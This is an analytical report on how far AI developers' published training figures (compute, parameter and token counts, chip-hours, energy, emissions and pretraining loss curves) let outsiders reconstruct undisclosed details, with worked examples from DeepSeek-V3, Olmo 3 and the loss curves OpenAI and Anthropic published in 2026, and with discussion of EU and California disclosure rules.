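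Outsiders can also estimate the size of sites in China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Chip shipments provide another check. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a trend clear enough to extrapolate. A company that published the size of such a site would therefore give away very little.

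The size of a cluster shows only the maximum compute a training run could have used, and that maximum is usually very high, because outsiders can't see what the chips are doing. Colossus 2 could perform 4.7 × 10^27 operations in three months at 40% utilization, 47 times Anthropic's 10^26 limit, but its owner may divide it among many experiments, several models and millions of customers. The world's total stock of chips doesn't help much either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of it.

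Existing thresholds depend entirely on developers' own reports, according to *Flop around and find out*, and rival nations could not rely on those reports in a treaty. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the EU, considers both declared and undeclared runs. For a declared run, an inspector can compare the reported compute with the records of the chips. An undeclared run is much harder to check because the inspector has to find it first. A run of 10^26 FLOP could occupy 2% of Colossus 2 for three months, or all of Horinger for four weeks, and neither would look unusual from outside.

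The useful disclosure is therefore the number of chip-hours each run used, with the type of chip. A regulator could use it to check the compute figure, and a rival would learn little more from it than from that figure. Publishing the size of the whole cluster is harmless but would mostly confirm what satellite pictures already show.

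## Working out a recipe from several published totals

Google declined to tell Wan and colleagues how much compute it had used to train Gemini 2.5, although it endorses the Frontier Model Forum's rules for counting compute. It said that a FLOP figure and a parameter count, together with a description of the architecture and a summary of the training data, could give competitors an idea of its approach. It added that the combination could help "bad actors triangulate even more specifics", and that reverse engineering might expose security vulnerabilities.

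This is a mosaic problem, in which facts that are harmless individually can reveal more when combined. Few companies explain themselves even this fully. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence calling the information proprietary, and Amazon said for 33 that it did not disclose the information.

Google's security argument is hard to follow. Knowing a model's size and compute gives no one more access to its weights, and Google did not describe an attack that the numbers would make easier. Its trade-secret argument is mostly a claim about what can be calculated from those numbers, so anyone can test it.

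### The algebra

Pretraining compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens. If C is the compute and r is the number of tokens per active parameter, then

active parameters = √(C / 6r)

tokens = √(Cr / 6)

Suppose a developer publishes only its training compute, C, which is 10^26 FLOP. If r, the number of training tokens per active parameter, is 20, close to the ratio that gets the lowest error from a fixed amount of compute, the model has about 0.9 trillion active parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. If r is 200, it has about 0.3 trillion active parameters and trained on 58 trillion tokens. Both pairs fit the published figure, as do many others.

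If the developer also publishes the token count, only one pair of parameter and token counts remains possible. A count of 58 trillion tokens implies 0.3 trillion active parameters, and ten times as many training tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal ratio. Erdil (2024) explains why a developer would do this in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. A small model trained for longer costs more to train than a larger one of equal ability but less to run, so the extra training pays off if enough people use the model. A rival can therefore get some idea of how much use the developer expected from two technical totals.

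If the type of chip is known, readers can work out the utilization from a third total, the number of chip-hours. Utilization is a measure of the engineers' skill. Energy use can replace chip-hours in this calculation because the power draw of each type of chip is public.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test

DeepSeek (2024) published all of these totals for DeepSeek-V3, so its report shows how well the method works. The model has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token. Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

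1. The compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. The chip time is 2.664 million × 3,600, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip.
4. The H800's peak is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the utilization was about 35%.
5. There were 400 tokens per active parameter, 20 times the ratio of 20 used above.
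6. DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 chips, so pretraining took about 54 days.

DeepSeek's engineers later reported measurements of 385 trillion operations per second and 38.9% utilization (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*), so the reconstruction was about 11% too low. Most of the gap comes from the computation that relates tokens to one another, which the rule of 6 leaves out. The engineers count about 250 billion operations per token in total, whereas the rule gives 222 billion. With their figure, the same calculation gives 386 trillion operations per second.

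Even DeepSeek has more than one figure for utilization. Zhao and colleagues also report 43.7%, which includes operations for relating each token to later ones, although the model uses only earlier ones. Both percentages are measured against the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast. An outsider with only the totals would calculate an ordinary utilization of 35% and would not learn that DeepSeek had made 8-bit training work at this scale, which was one of its main engineering achievements.

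If DeepSeek had withheld one of the three figures, an outsider who knew the other two and the type of chip could have worked it out by guessing the chips' utilization.

| Withheld figure | Estimate at 30% | Estimate at 40% | Estimate at 50% | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 43 billion | 53 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 12.8 trillion | 17.1 trillion | 21.4 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
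| Pretraining chip-hours | 3.1 million | 2.3 million | 1.8 million | 2.7 million |

Guessing 40% gives each figure to within about 15%, and the worst estimate in the table is off by less than half. Withholding one total when all the others are published therefore protects very little.

Withholding two totals works much better than withholding one. From chip-hours alone, an outsider who guesses 40% utilization can estimate 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but must assume a ratio of tokens to parameters to estimate the model's size. A ratio of 20 gives 178 billion active parameters, nearly five times the real number, and a ratio of 200 gives 56 billion, which is still about 50% too high.

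The total parameter count is the best support for Google's worry. Suppose DeepSeek had published that count, the tokens and the chip-hours, but had not mentioned that the model had experts. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, each chip would have had to perform 6,200 trillion operations per second, more than six times its peak. An outsider would know from these three totals that the model used only a fraction of its parameters on each token, which is an important feature of the architecture. Assuming that the chips ran at 30% to 50% of their peak, the outsider would put that fraction between 1 in 21 and 1 in 13, close to the actual 1 in 18.

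### What price and speed add

Outsiders can estimate some details the developer hasn't published from the model's price and speed, which depend on its size. Reading a token of input takes about 2 operations per active parameter. At $2 per hour for a chip that performs 10^15 useful operations per second, a dollar buys 1.8 × 10^18 operations. If a company charges $3 per million input tokens and doesn't lose money on them, its model can therefore have at most about 2.7 trillion active parameters.

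The real number is usually far below this ceiling. Qwen3 Coder, an open model, has 35 billion active parameters, so a million input tokens should cost about 4 cents to process. One hosting company charged 40 cents, which would cover the cost of running a model with ten times as many active parameters. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence, so the ceiling is probably even looser for closed models.

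Output speed gives another ceiling. To produce a token, the chips have to read the active parameters from memory. If a group of chips can read 40 terabytes per second and the model writes 100 tokens per second for a user, the chips can read 400 gigabytes for each token. At one byte per parameter, the model has at most 400 billion active parameters. (The memory speed is an invented example.)

In December 2024 Erdil used both kinds of evidence to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Erdil compared these figures with a model of the cost of serving GPT-4 on newer chips, and estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 200 billion total parameters. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two.

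Several things blur such estimates:

- A company serves many users at once, and their tokens go to different experts, so the chips have to read many more parameters than any one token uses. As Epoch AI explained in a follow-up, a model with experts is cheaper to run than an ordinary model with the same total parameters but dearer than one with the same active parameters. Price and speed therefore depend on both counts.
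- Some models draft several tokens at a time and check them together, which raises the speed without any change in size.
- The links between chips matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek-V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second on the network they described, but about 1,200 on Nvidia's faster GB200 system. (The second figure is theoretical.) An outsider who assumed the wrong network could badly misjudge the model's size.

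### What a model's answers add

A model's knowledge is also evidence of its size, because it needs parameters to store obscure facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity to open models of known size and used the results to estimate the size of closed ones. Scores follow total parameters more closely than active parameters. In tests on open models, half of the estimates were within a factor of about 1.5 of the true size, but the 90% range for any one model is about threefold in either direction.

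Even that may be optimistic. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, which inflated small models' scores, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They took the change as a sign that the method was fragile and did not claim to have found the true size. Li has since changed the scoring and now reports ranges.

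Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, more cautiously estimates only a lower limit on a model's size, based on how well the model continues fragments of well-known texts. The results still show that some developers have greatly enlarged their models from one generation to the next, while others have kept theirs below a certain size. Companies that never published a parameter count have therefore revealed part of their strategy.

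An outsider could combine Li's estimate of total parameters with an estimate of active parameters based on price. If the first could be wrong by a factor of three and the second by a factor of two, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of six. If the outsider estimated that 1 parameter in 20 is active, the true share could then be anywhere from about 1 in 3 to 1 in 120. DeepSeek's totals narrowed the same ratio to between 1 in 13 and 1 in 21, so publishing such totals would still give rivals information they could not work out from the product.

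### Which models share a pretraining run

Developers often make several models from one pretraining run by varying the later training. Published totals reveal more when readers know which models share a run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company reports 6 × 10^25 FLOP for one model and 8 × 10^25 for its successor. If both started from the same pretraining run and the first had very little RL, the later stages of the second took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of its total. Readers could then estimate how much compute the company uses for RL.

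Li tests for a shared training run by comparing models' mistakes. Two models trained separately may both fail to answer an obscure question, but they rarely give the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5-pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the obscure questions they both got wrong, while the median for models from different companies was zero. Li treats 30% or more as a sign of the same underlying model, 10% to 30% as a sign of common ancestry, and less than 10% as a sign of retraining. The test correctly links Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic has described as related. They gave the same wrong answer to 89% of the questions they both got wrong, though there were only nine such questions.

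By this test, OpenAI retrained for each of GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4. Other outsiders measured how much each model knows about each month's events, since a new pretraining run usually brings in newer text. They concluded that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all came from one run and that GPT-5.2 came from a new one, so the two methods disagree about 5.1. Li's comparisons rest on only 11 to 48 shared mistakes each, and Li concedes that they can't distinguish a new run from heavy changes to an old model, so the question is open.

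Shared mistakes can also hint at where a developer got its data. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched four models from other companies on 36% to 50% of shared mistakes, which would make sense if Baidu had trained it heavily on text from several other models. If so, outsiders learned part of its data recipe without using any published totals.

### What totals leave out

Nobody can calculate the share of code in DeepSeek's training data from the total of 14.8 trillion tokens. The compute, parameters and chip-hours would have been the same if DeepSeek had trained on as many tokens of unfiltered web pages, although the model would have been much worse.

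Besides totals, DeepSeek's report gives the number of layers, the 256 specialised experts in most layers and the 8 that each token uses, the batch size, and the learning rate at each stage. But DeepSeek says little about its data mixture beyond having raised the share of mathematics and programming, covered more languages and removed redundant text. Someone with every total and nearly every hyperparameter would still have to work out what data to train the model on.

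Totals can even mislead readers about how much a training stage mattered. Fine-tuning and RL took only 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%. Yet DeepSeek used these stages to teach the model from reasoning examples written by an internal version of R1, and reports a notable improvement in its reasoning. The chip-hours exclude the compute used to make R1, and readers can't learn from them which tasks DeepSeek used or how it scored the answers.

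A rival could not work out fixes for instability from published totals either, even with utilization given to three digits. DeepSeek reports that pretraining had no loss spikes it could not recover from and that it never had to return to an earlier saved version. One risk in a model with experts is that a few of them get most of the work. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bias, which it lowered slightly after a step if the expert was overloaded and raised slightly if the expert was underused.

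### Judging the whole set

Outsiders can combine published totals to calculate details a developer hasn't published, so the developer has to judge the hazard of its disclosures as a set. Before publishing a figure, it should list what is already public and what outsiders can estimate from the product, then work out what the new figure would let them calculate. The hazard of publishing the figure depends on everything rivals would newly learn, including what they could calculate from it.

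This rule gives Google's mosaic argument less force than Google suggests. The argument is a good reason to withhold or round some totals, but it only weakly supports withholding all of them. Compute alone doesn't reveal the split between parameters and tokens, so Google could publish its compute while keeping the active parameters and tokens private. Rivals might then use Gemini's price to estimate the active parameters, and therefore the tokens, to within a factor of two, but those estimates would fall far short of the full recipe.

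Rounding also helps, because a reconstruction can't be much more precise than its roughest input. If a developer gives its exact token count but says only that compute was between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the estimate of active parameters has a tenfold range. The EU's documentation form also limits reconstruction, whether or not its drafters intended this, because it gives companies that build on a model too few totals to complete the calculation. The AI Office can request all the totals, and it needs them to detect false figures by comparing each one with the value calculated from the others, the same calculation a rival could use to recover a missing figure.

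How much would a rival gain if it did complete the calculation?

Knowing how the leader split its compute between parameters and tokens would save a rival some test runs. Skipping 30 runs, each using a thousandth of the final compute, would save 3% of the main run's compute, or less than three days of a 90-day run. Even this assumes that the leader's choice suits a rival with different data and customers. Knowing the leader's utilization would save less, because it would give the rival a target but no way to reach it.

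The fraction of active parameters is more valuable to a rival. Small experiments may not show whether a very sparse design (one with a small fraction of its parameters active) works at full scale, so proof that it does could save a rival from risking an expensive training run to find out. DeepSeek's report has already shown that a design with 1 in 18 parameters active works, so a leading developer that used a similar fraction today would reveal little by confirming it.

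Rivals could learn where to look for gains from the share of compute spent on RL, but they would still need the resources to pursue them. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could not easily have scaled up GPT-5's post-training further, because it lacked the time and compute for experiments or the high-quality training data. Rivals would face the same shortages.

Connor Leahy knew GPT-2's size and had enough chips to copy it, but his attempt failed, which shows that published totals can be of little use. This is only one case, and a professional team would have done better, but it would also have needed the totals less.

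The exception is a reconstruction that surprises people. If a leading model turned out to have a tenth of the active parameters everyone had assumed, rivals would learn that some unknown method made this possible, and they might start looking for it. Before publishing, a developer can check for this by doing the outsiders' calculation itself and comparing the result with what rivals believe.

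## Energy use and emissions of training

Readers can roughly estimate a training run's compute from its published electricity use, because chips of a given type do a fairly predictable amount of arithmetic per unit of energy. Publishing energy use is therefore about as hazardous as publishing compute, which is not very hazardous for most models. It is less clear who needs the energy figure for each model, since grid planners, residents and customers mostly want other information.

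### How the figures are calculated

The two basic formulas are

energy = chip-hours × average power per chip × overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the grid

Overhead covers the rest of the servers, the network, and the building's cooling and power losses. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) applied this method to Olmo 3, a family of fully open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They measured each chip's power more than once a second, then multiplied by 1.74 for the other computing equipment and by 1.2 for the building. Pretraining the larger model took about 1.05 million chip-hours at roughly 650 watts, so it used 1.05 million × 0.65 kW × 1.74 × 1.2, or about 1,420,000 kWh. The Texas grid that supplied it emits 0.332 kg of CO2 per kWh, so pretraining produced about 470 tonnes.

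Developers don't all count overhead the same way. The same run would come to about 680 MWh for the chips alone and 820 MWh with the building's overhead but not the other equipment. A reader who doesn't know what was counted could be wrong by a factor of two.

Emissions figures vary even more. Location-based figures use the average carbon intensity of the data centre's local grid. Market-based figures account for the clean electricity the company has bought through contracts and certificates, wherever it was generated. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 reports 11,390 tonnes of location-based emissions for the whole family of models, but zero market-based emissions because Meta matches its electricity use with renewable energy. The market-based figure reflects Meta's purchasing, so it would still be zero for a training run ten times as large.

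Both of these are operational emissions, which come from running the chips. Manufacturing emissions come from making the chips, and analysts usually spread them over a chip's working life. Morrison and colleagues assumed a working life of four years and attributed 172 of Olmo 3's 4,251 tonnes, or 4%, to manufacturing. On a grid with a tenth of the carbon intensity, the share would have been about 30%. These numbers are rough because chip makers don't publish the emissions from making their products.

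### What developers have published

| Model | What the figures cover | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Pretraining; energy for the chips only | 74 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Training; energy for the chips only | 1,022 | 420 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Pretraining; energy for the chips only | 257 | 101 |
| Olmo 3, final runs | All stages, whole data centre | 1,947 | 647 |
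| Olmo 3, whole project | Final runs, experiments, synthetic data; emissions include hardware | 12,300 | 4,251 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Training, 18 months of use, hardware | Unpublished | 20,400 |

The first three rows come from a comparison in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on Olmo 3's predecessor.

The final runs account for less than a sixth of Olmo 3's energy. Leaving aside synthetic data, 82% of the chip-hours went to experiments, failed runs and other development work. Morrison and colleagues note a similar estimate by Epoch AI, based on financial disclosures, that final runs take 10–23% of research compute spending at three large AI companies. Few developers report anything, and most of those report only the final run, which leaves out most of the energy. Morrison and colleagues suggest that these developers could at least publish a multiplier, such as "development used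 five times as much as the final run".

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) describes a life-cycle analysis that outside consultancies reviewed. The analysis is unusually broad and includes location-based electricity emissions and hardware manufacturing. But it combines training with 18 months of use and gives no energy figure, so readers can't tell how much of the 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent came from training. Mistral recommends calculating the share that comes from use but would make publishing it optional.

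Most companies publish much less. According to Stanford HAI, ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index disclosed none of the Index's key environmental information on energy, carbon and water: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral is probably on the list because the Index scored a different model, Medium 3. DeepSeek's lack of disclosure matters less because its published chip-hours are enough to estimate its energy use. At Olmo 3's rate of about 1.36 kWh per chip-hour, DeepSeek-V3 would have used roughly 3,800 MWh.

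Models with published energy or emissions figures get little use. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) examined May 2025 traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Models whose developers directly disclosed energy or emissions handled 2% of the tokens, and models with no usable information handled 84%. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) reported in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its greenhouse gas emissions by August 2026.

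### What the rules require

The EU AI Act requires providers to document total energy use, known or estimated, but the European Commission's form lets them enter "N/A" if a chip or cloud supplier has withheld critical information, as long as they say what is missing. A Member of the European Parliament complained that the Act contains no such exemption, and the Commission replied that it could only accept or reject the Code of Practice as a whole. The EU's Ombudswoman opened an inquiry early in 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed it on 8 October, encouraging the Commission to meet the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

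The complaint seems right in substance. The form allows providers to estimate energy use from computing resources, and a developer that knows its chip-hours can multiply them by the chip's rated power. The estimate might be wrong by a factor of two, but it would still be more useful than "N/A".

The Commission is also working on a standard method for measuring the energy used in both training and using AI. It consulted developers in April and May 2026, and the results may lead to an energy label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

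California's SB 253 requires emissions reports for whole companies rather than individual models. It covers companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report Scope 1 emissions, from fuel they burn themselves, and Scope 2 emissions, from the energy they buy. The first reports were due on 10 November 2026. For that year only, a company could instead state that it had no emissions data in December 2024 and was not collecting any, according to Terrascope's *SB 253 compliance roadmap*.

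Companies were also supposed to report Scope 3 emissions (those of their suppliers and customers) from 2027. Just before the November deadline, a federal appeals court let the first reports go ahead but halted enforcement of the Scope 3 rules (Mirza, 2026, *What’s next for California’s climate laws following an appeals court split decision*). Raimonde and Maxwell had pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic might classify most of their emissions as Scope 3 because they rent data centres from other companies. They expected this to delay disclosure by a year. Unless the state wins an appeal, companies that classify their emissions this way may never have to report most of them in California. The data centres' owners may report the same electricity use as their own, but combined with that of everything else they run.

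### Working back from energy to compute

AI21 Labs's 2024 disclosure, since withdrawn, included both training compute and energy use, so it is a good test of how much an energy figure reveals. Wan and colleagues give the two figures as 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and 570,000 to 760,000 kWh. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so the run used 2.05 to 2.74 × 10^12 joules and performed 220 to 290 billion operations per joule.

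If AI21 had published only the energy used in training, an outsider could have estimated the compute using the number of operations per joule from other developers' runs. In the table below, compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, and energy includes the data center's overhead.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Energy (MWh) | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 81 | 290 billion |
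| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1,124 | 180 billion |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.7 × 10^23 | 157 | 300 billion |
| OLMo 2 13B | 4.4 × 10^23 | 288 | 420 billion |

Using the lowest and highest ratios of operations per joule, an outsider would have estimated AI21's compute at 3.7 × 10^23 and 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP, both within a factor of two of the true figure. A ratio of 300 billion operations per joule and the middle of AI21's energy range would have given 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 20% too high. Many estimates of compute from benchmark scores are much less accurate.

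The estimate is less accurate if the outsider doesn't know the type of chip. At full rated power, Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1.8 times as many operations per joule as the older A100, and newer chips do better still. A ratio of compute to energy taken from pretraining would also overestimate the compute of a model that had a lot of RL. In Olmo 3's RL stage, the chips that updated the model spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for others to generate answers, and drew only 130 to 220 watts.

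Some energy figures are just chip-hours multiplied by a fixed power draw. Morrison and colleagues found that Meta's Llama reports assumed the chips drew full power throughout. Dividing the 1,022 MWh for Llama 3.1 8B by the H100's 0.7 kW therefore gives 1.46 million chip-hours. That total implies a utilization of 14%, so it probably includes work beyond the main run, which would explain the low ratio in the table.

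Publishing training energy and the type of chip therefore reveals about as much as publishing compute. A developer that considers its compute too sensitive to publish should be equally careful with energy. If it already publishes compute, adding energy mainly reveals its chip utilization, which is of little use to rivals.

The EU's form does not account for the link between training energy and compute. Providers report compute to national authorities only as an order of magnitude, which leaves a tenfold range, but they report training energy to two significant figures. If a provider reports 12,000 MWh, an official can estimate that training used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, probably to within a factor of two. Rounding the compute therefore protects much less than it appears to, though this does little harm because the authorities must keep the documents confidential.

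Emissions figures usually reveal less about compute than energy figures do. AI21 gave a range of 2 to 300 tonnes, which is far too wide to show how much compute it used. But anyone who knows the grid can divide a precise location-based emissions figure by the grid's carbon intensity to get the energy used.

### What yearly company totals hide

At Olmo 3's rate of energy use per H100-hour, the 70 million H100-hours needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 94,000 MWh. A company whose data centres draw an average of one gigawatt uses 8.8 million MWh a year, so the run would be about 1% of its annual total. Nobody could identify the run from that total, and a rival would learn only the rough size of the company's operations, which is already known.

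A yearly total also omits nearly every other detail. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) compares Google's and Microsoft's reports to a restaurant bill that doesn't separate the food from the drinks. Eric Masanet, who studies data centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that these reports don't list AI separately. Readers can't tell from them whether a company's emissions rose because it trained larger models, gained customers or expanded an unrelated cloud business.

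Even so, a yearly total would be an improvement for companies that publish nothing. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) had to estimate from Anthropic's announced computing deals that the company could emit 32 million tonnes of CO2 in 2028. That is slightly more than the 31 million tonnes a year that Harvard scientists estimated for America's largest data centres, according to the journalist Emily Atkin. Company figures would help show whether the forecast for one company is higher because of very fast growth, an undercount of the sites or an overestimate of the deals.

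### Who needs figures for each model

Grid planners need to know how much power each site will draw and when, but not which model the chips are training. Spread over 90 days, the 94,000 MWh run would average about 44 megawatts, which matters to a planner only as part of the load at a particular substation.

Residents also need figures for each site, including its water use and any gas turbines. A water figure for a model can easily mislead them. Olmo 3's development consumed about 15.9 million litres, but the data centre recirculates its cooling water, so all but a small amount used in manufacturing went to generating electricity. The European Commission has approved a scheme to rate data centres on energy efficiency, subject to a two-month review by the Parliament and Council. Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* says the ratings should help planners and the public.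 The scheme requires no information about training runs.

Climate regulators mostly need totals for companies and sites, because those are what they can tax or limit. They also need location-based figures alongside market-based ones, or a company's emissions could appear to fall while its data centres burned more gas.

Customers need energy figures for each model, but mainly for using it rather than training it. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites an estimate that use accounts for 60% of AI's energy consumption. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) argues that developers should publish independently verifiable figures for particular tasks, because energy use varies so much from task to task.

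A customer who compares models only by training energy could choose the one that uses more energy overall. For example, one hypothetical model takes 1,000 MWh to train and 1 watt-hour per answer, while a smaller model, trained for longer, takes 2,000 MWh to train and 0.5 watt-hours per answer. After 10 billion answers, the first would have used 11,000 MWh in total and the second 7,000 MWh.

The strongest reason to report training energy for each model is that the AI Office could use it to check the declared compute, as it can with chip-days. This works only if the provider measured the energy, because an estimate calculated from a false compute figure would match that figure.

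## Pretraining loss curves

Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage of training worked, not how much went into it or what recipe was used. Two developers can spend the same compute and get models of very different quality. Leading developers almost never published their pretraining loss before November 2026. 机器之心 explains that they treated it as one of their most sensitive secrets because it reflects a company's data, architecture and methods all at once.

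Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token, the evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If the model gave "really" a probability of 0.25, "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.5 (invented numbers), then

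loss = (1.39 + 0.22 + 0.69) / 3 ≈ 0.77

A prediction that is certain and correct adds nothing to the loss, while a confident mistake adds a lot. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is why developers also call the loss log-perplexity. A loss of 0.77, for example, is a perplexity of about 2.2. A "loss curve" often shows the loss falling during a single training run, but the curves published in late 2026 have one point for each model.

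### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre training GPT 4.5*, OpenAI keeps such code out of its training data, so a model can't score well by memorising it, as it might on a public benchmark.

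overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has now gone below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. In terms of Raschka's calculation, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% at a loss of 0.99 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% at 0.69.

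Pachocki wanted developers to have a common measure of progress, partly as a basis for shared limits on development. He admitted that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. It runs from Claude 1 to three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2 on general capability.

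Nobody can tell from the two curves which company has the lower loss. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, so only the curves' shapes are comparable. The units differ because loss is averaged per token and models divide text into tokens differently, as O’Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to 230 for both. If one splits the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250 longer ones, their losses are 0.77 and 0.92.

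Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem, but a model also does better on text that resembles its training data. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used benchmarks to compare datasets from different years, although the benchmarks made its results noisier.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

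*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten for this ratio, depending on how one fits the trend.

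The ratio is so high partly because the earlier rate was so low. At 0.022 a year, the decline from late 2022 to early 2026 comes to about 0.07, less than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. After GPT-4, OpenAI's loss hardly improved for almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 on this measure. If loss had fallen by 0.04 a year before 2026, which would still be slow, the later rate would be only four times as fast.

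This supports a less dramatic explanation from a commenter on LessWrong. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, which let it apply two years of ordinary research at once and use chips it had not been able to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described the model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research. Spud became GPT-5.5, and at its launch in April, Pachocki called the previous two years "surprisingly slow", according to the newsletter Natural 20 (2026). gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but criticises Cotra and colleagues for leaving out the explanation.

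The backlog of delayed research explains the timing well, but probably not the whole drop. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of the improvement came after the model that was supposed to contain the delayed research. gw attributes the rest to a quick series of larger runs. Later models should help settle this, because progress should slow once a backlog runs out. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take less than six months at the 2026 rate and more than three years at the earlier rate.

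Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. There are at least three ways this could happen:

- OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it didn't correct for the change, longer tokens would have raised the loss of later models and made progress look slower than it was. This could exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but a change made in 2024 can't have caused the drop itself.
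- OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. Since every model predicts the same files, bad luck in choosing them would affect all the models, though not necessarily equally.
- Newer models train on more code, so they may have improved more on code than on other text.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence against the third possibility. He measured the loss of 19 open models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data, and the three results correlated strongly. But he tested none of OpenAI's models, so a second curve from OpenAI, measured on ordinary prose, would be better evidence.

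According to Techkoll, METR's researchers think that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the acceleration is less clear, partly because the loss had never stopped falling.

Cotra and colleagues also discuss what more data would help. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show how much of the drop came from larger runs. That graph would not distinguish two years of saved-up research from a recent speedup in research, since both make training more efficient.

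### What loss misses

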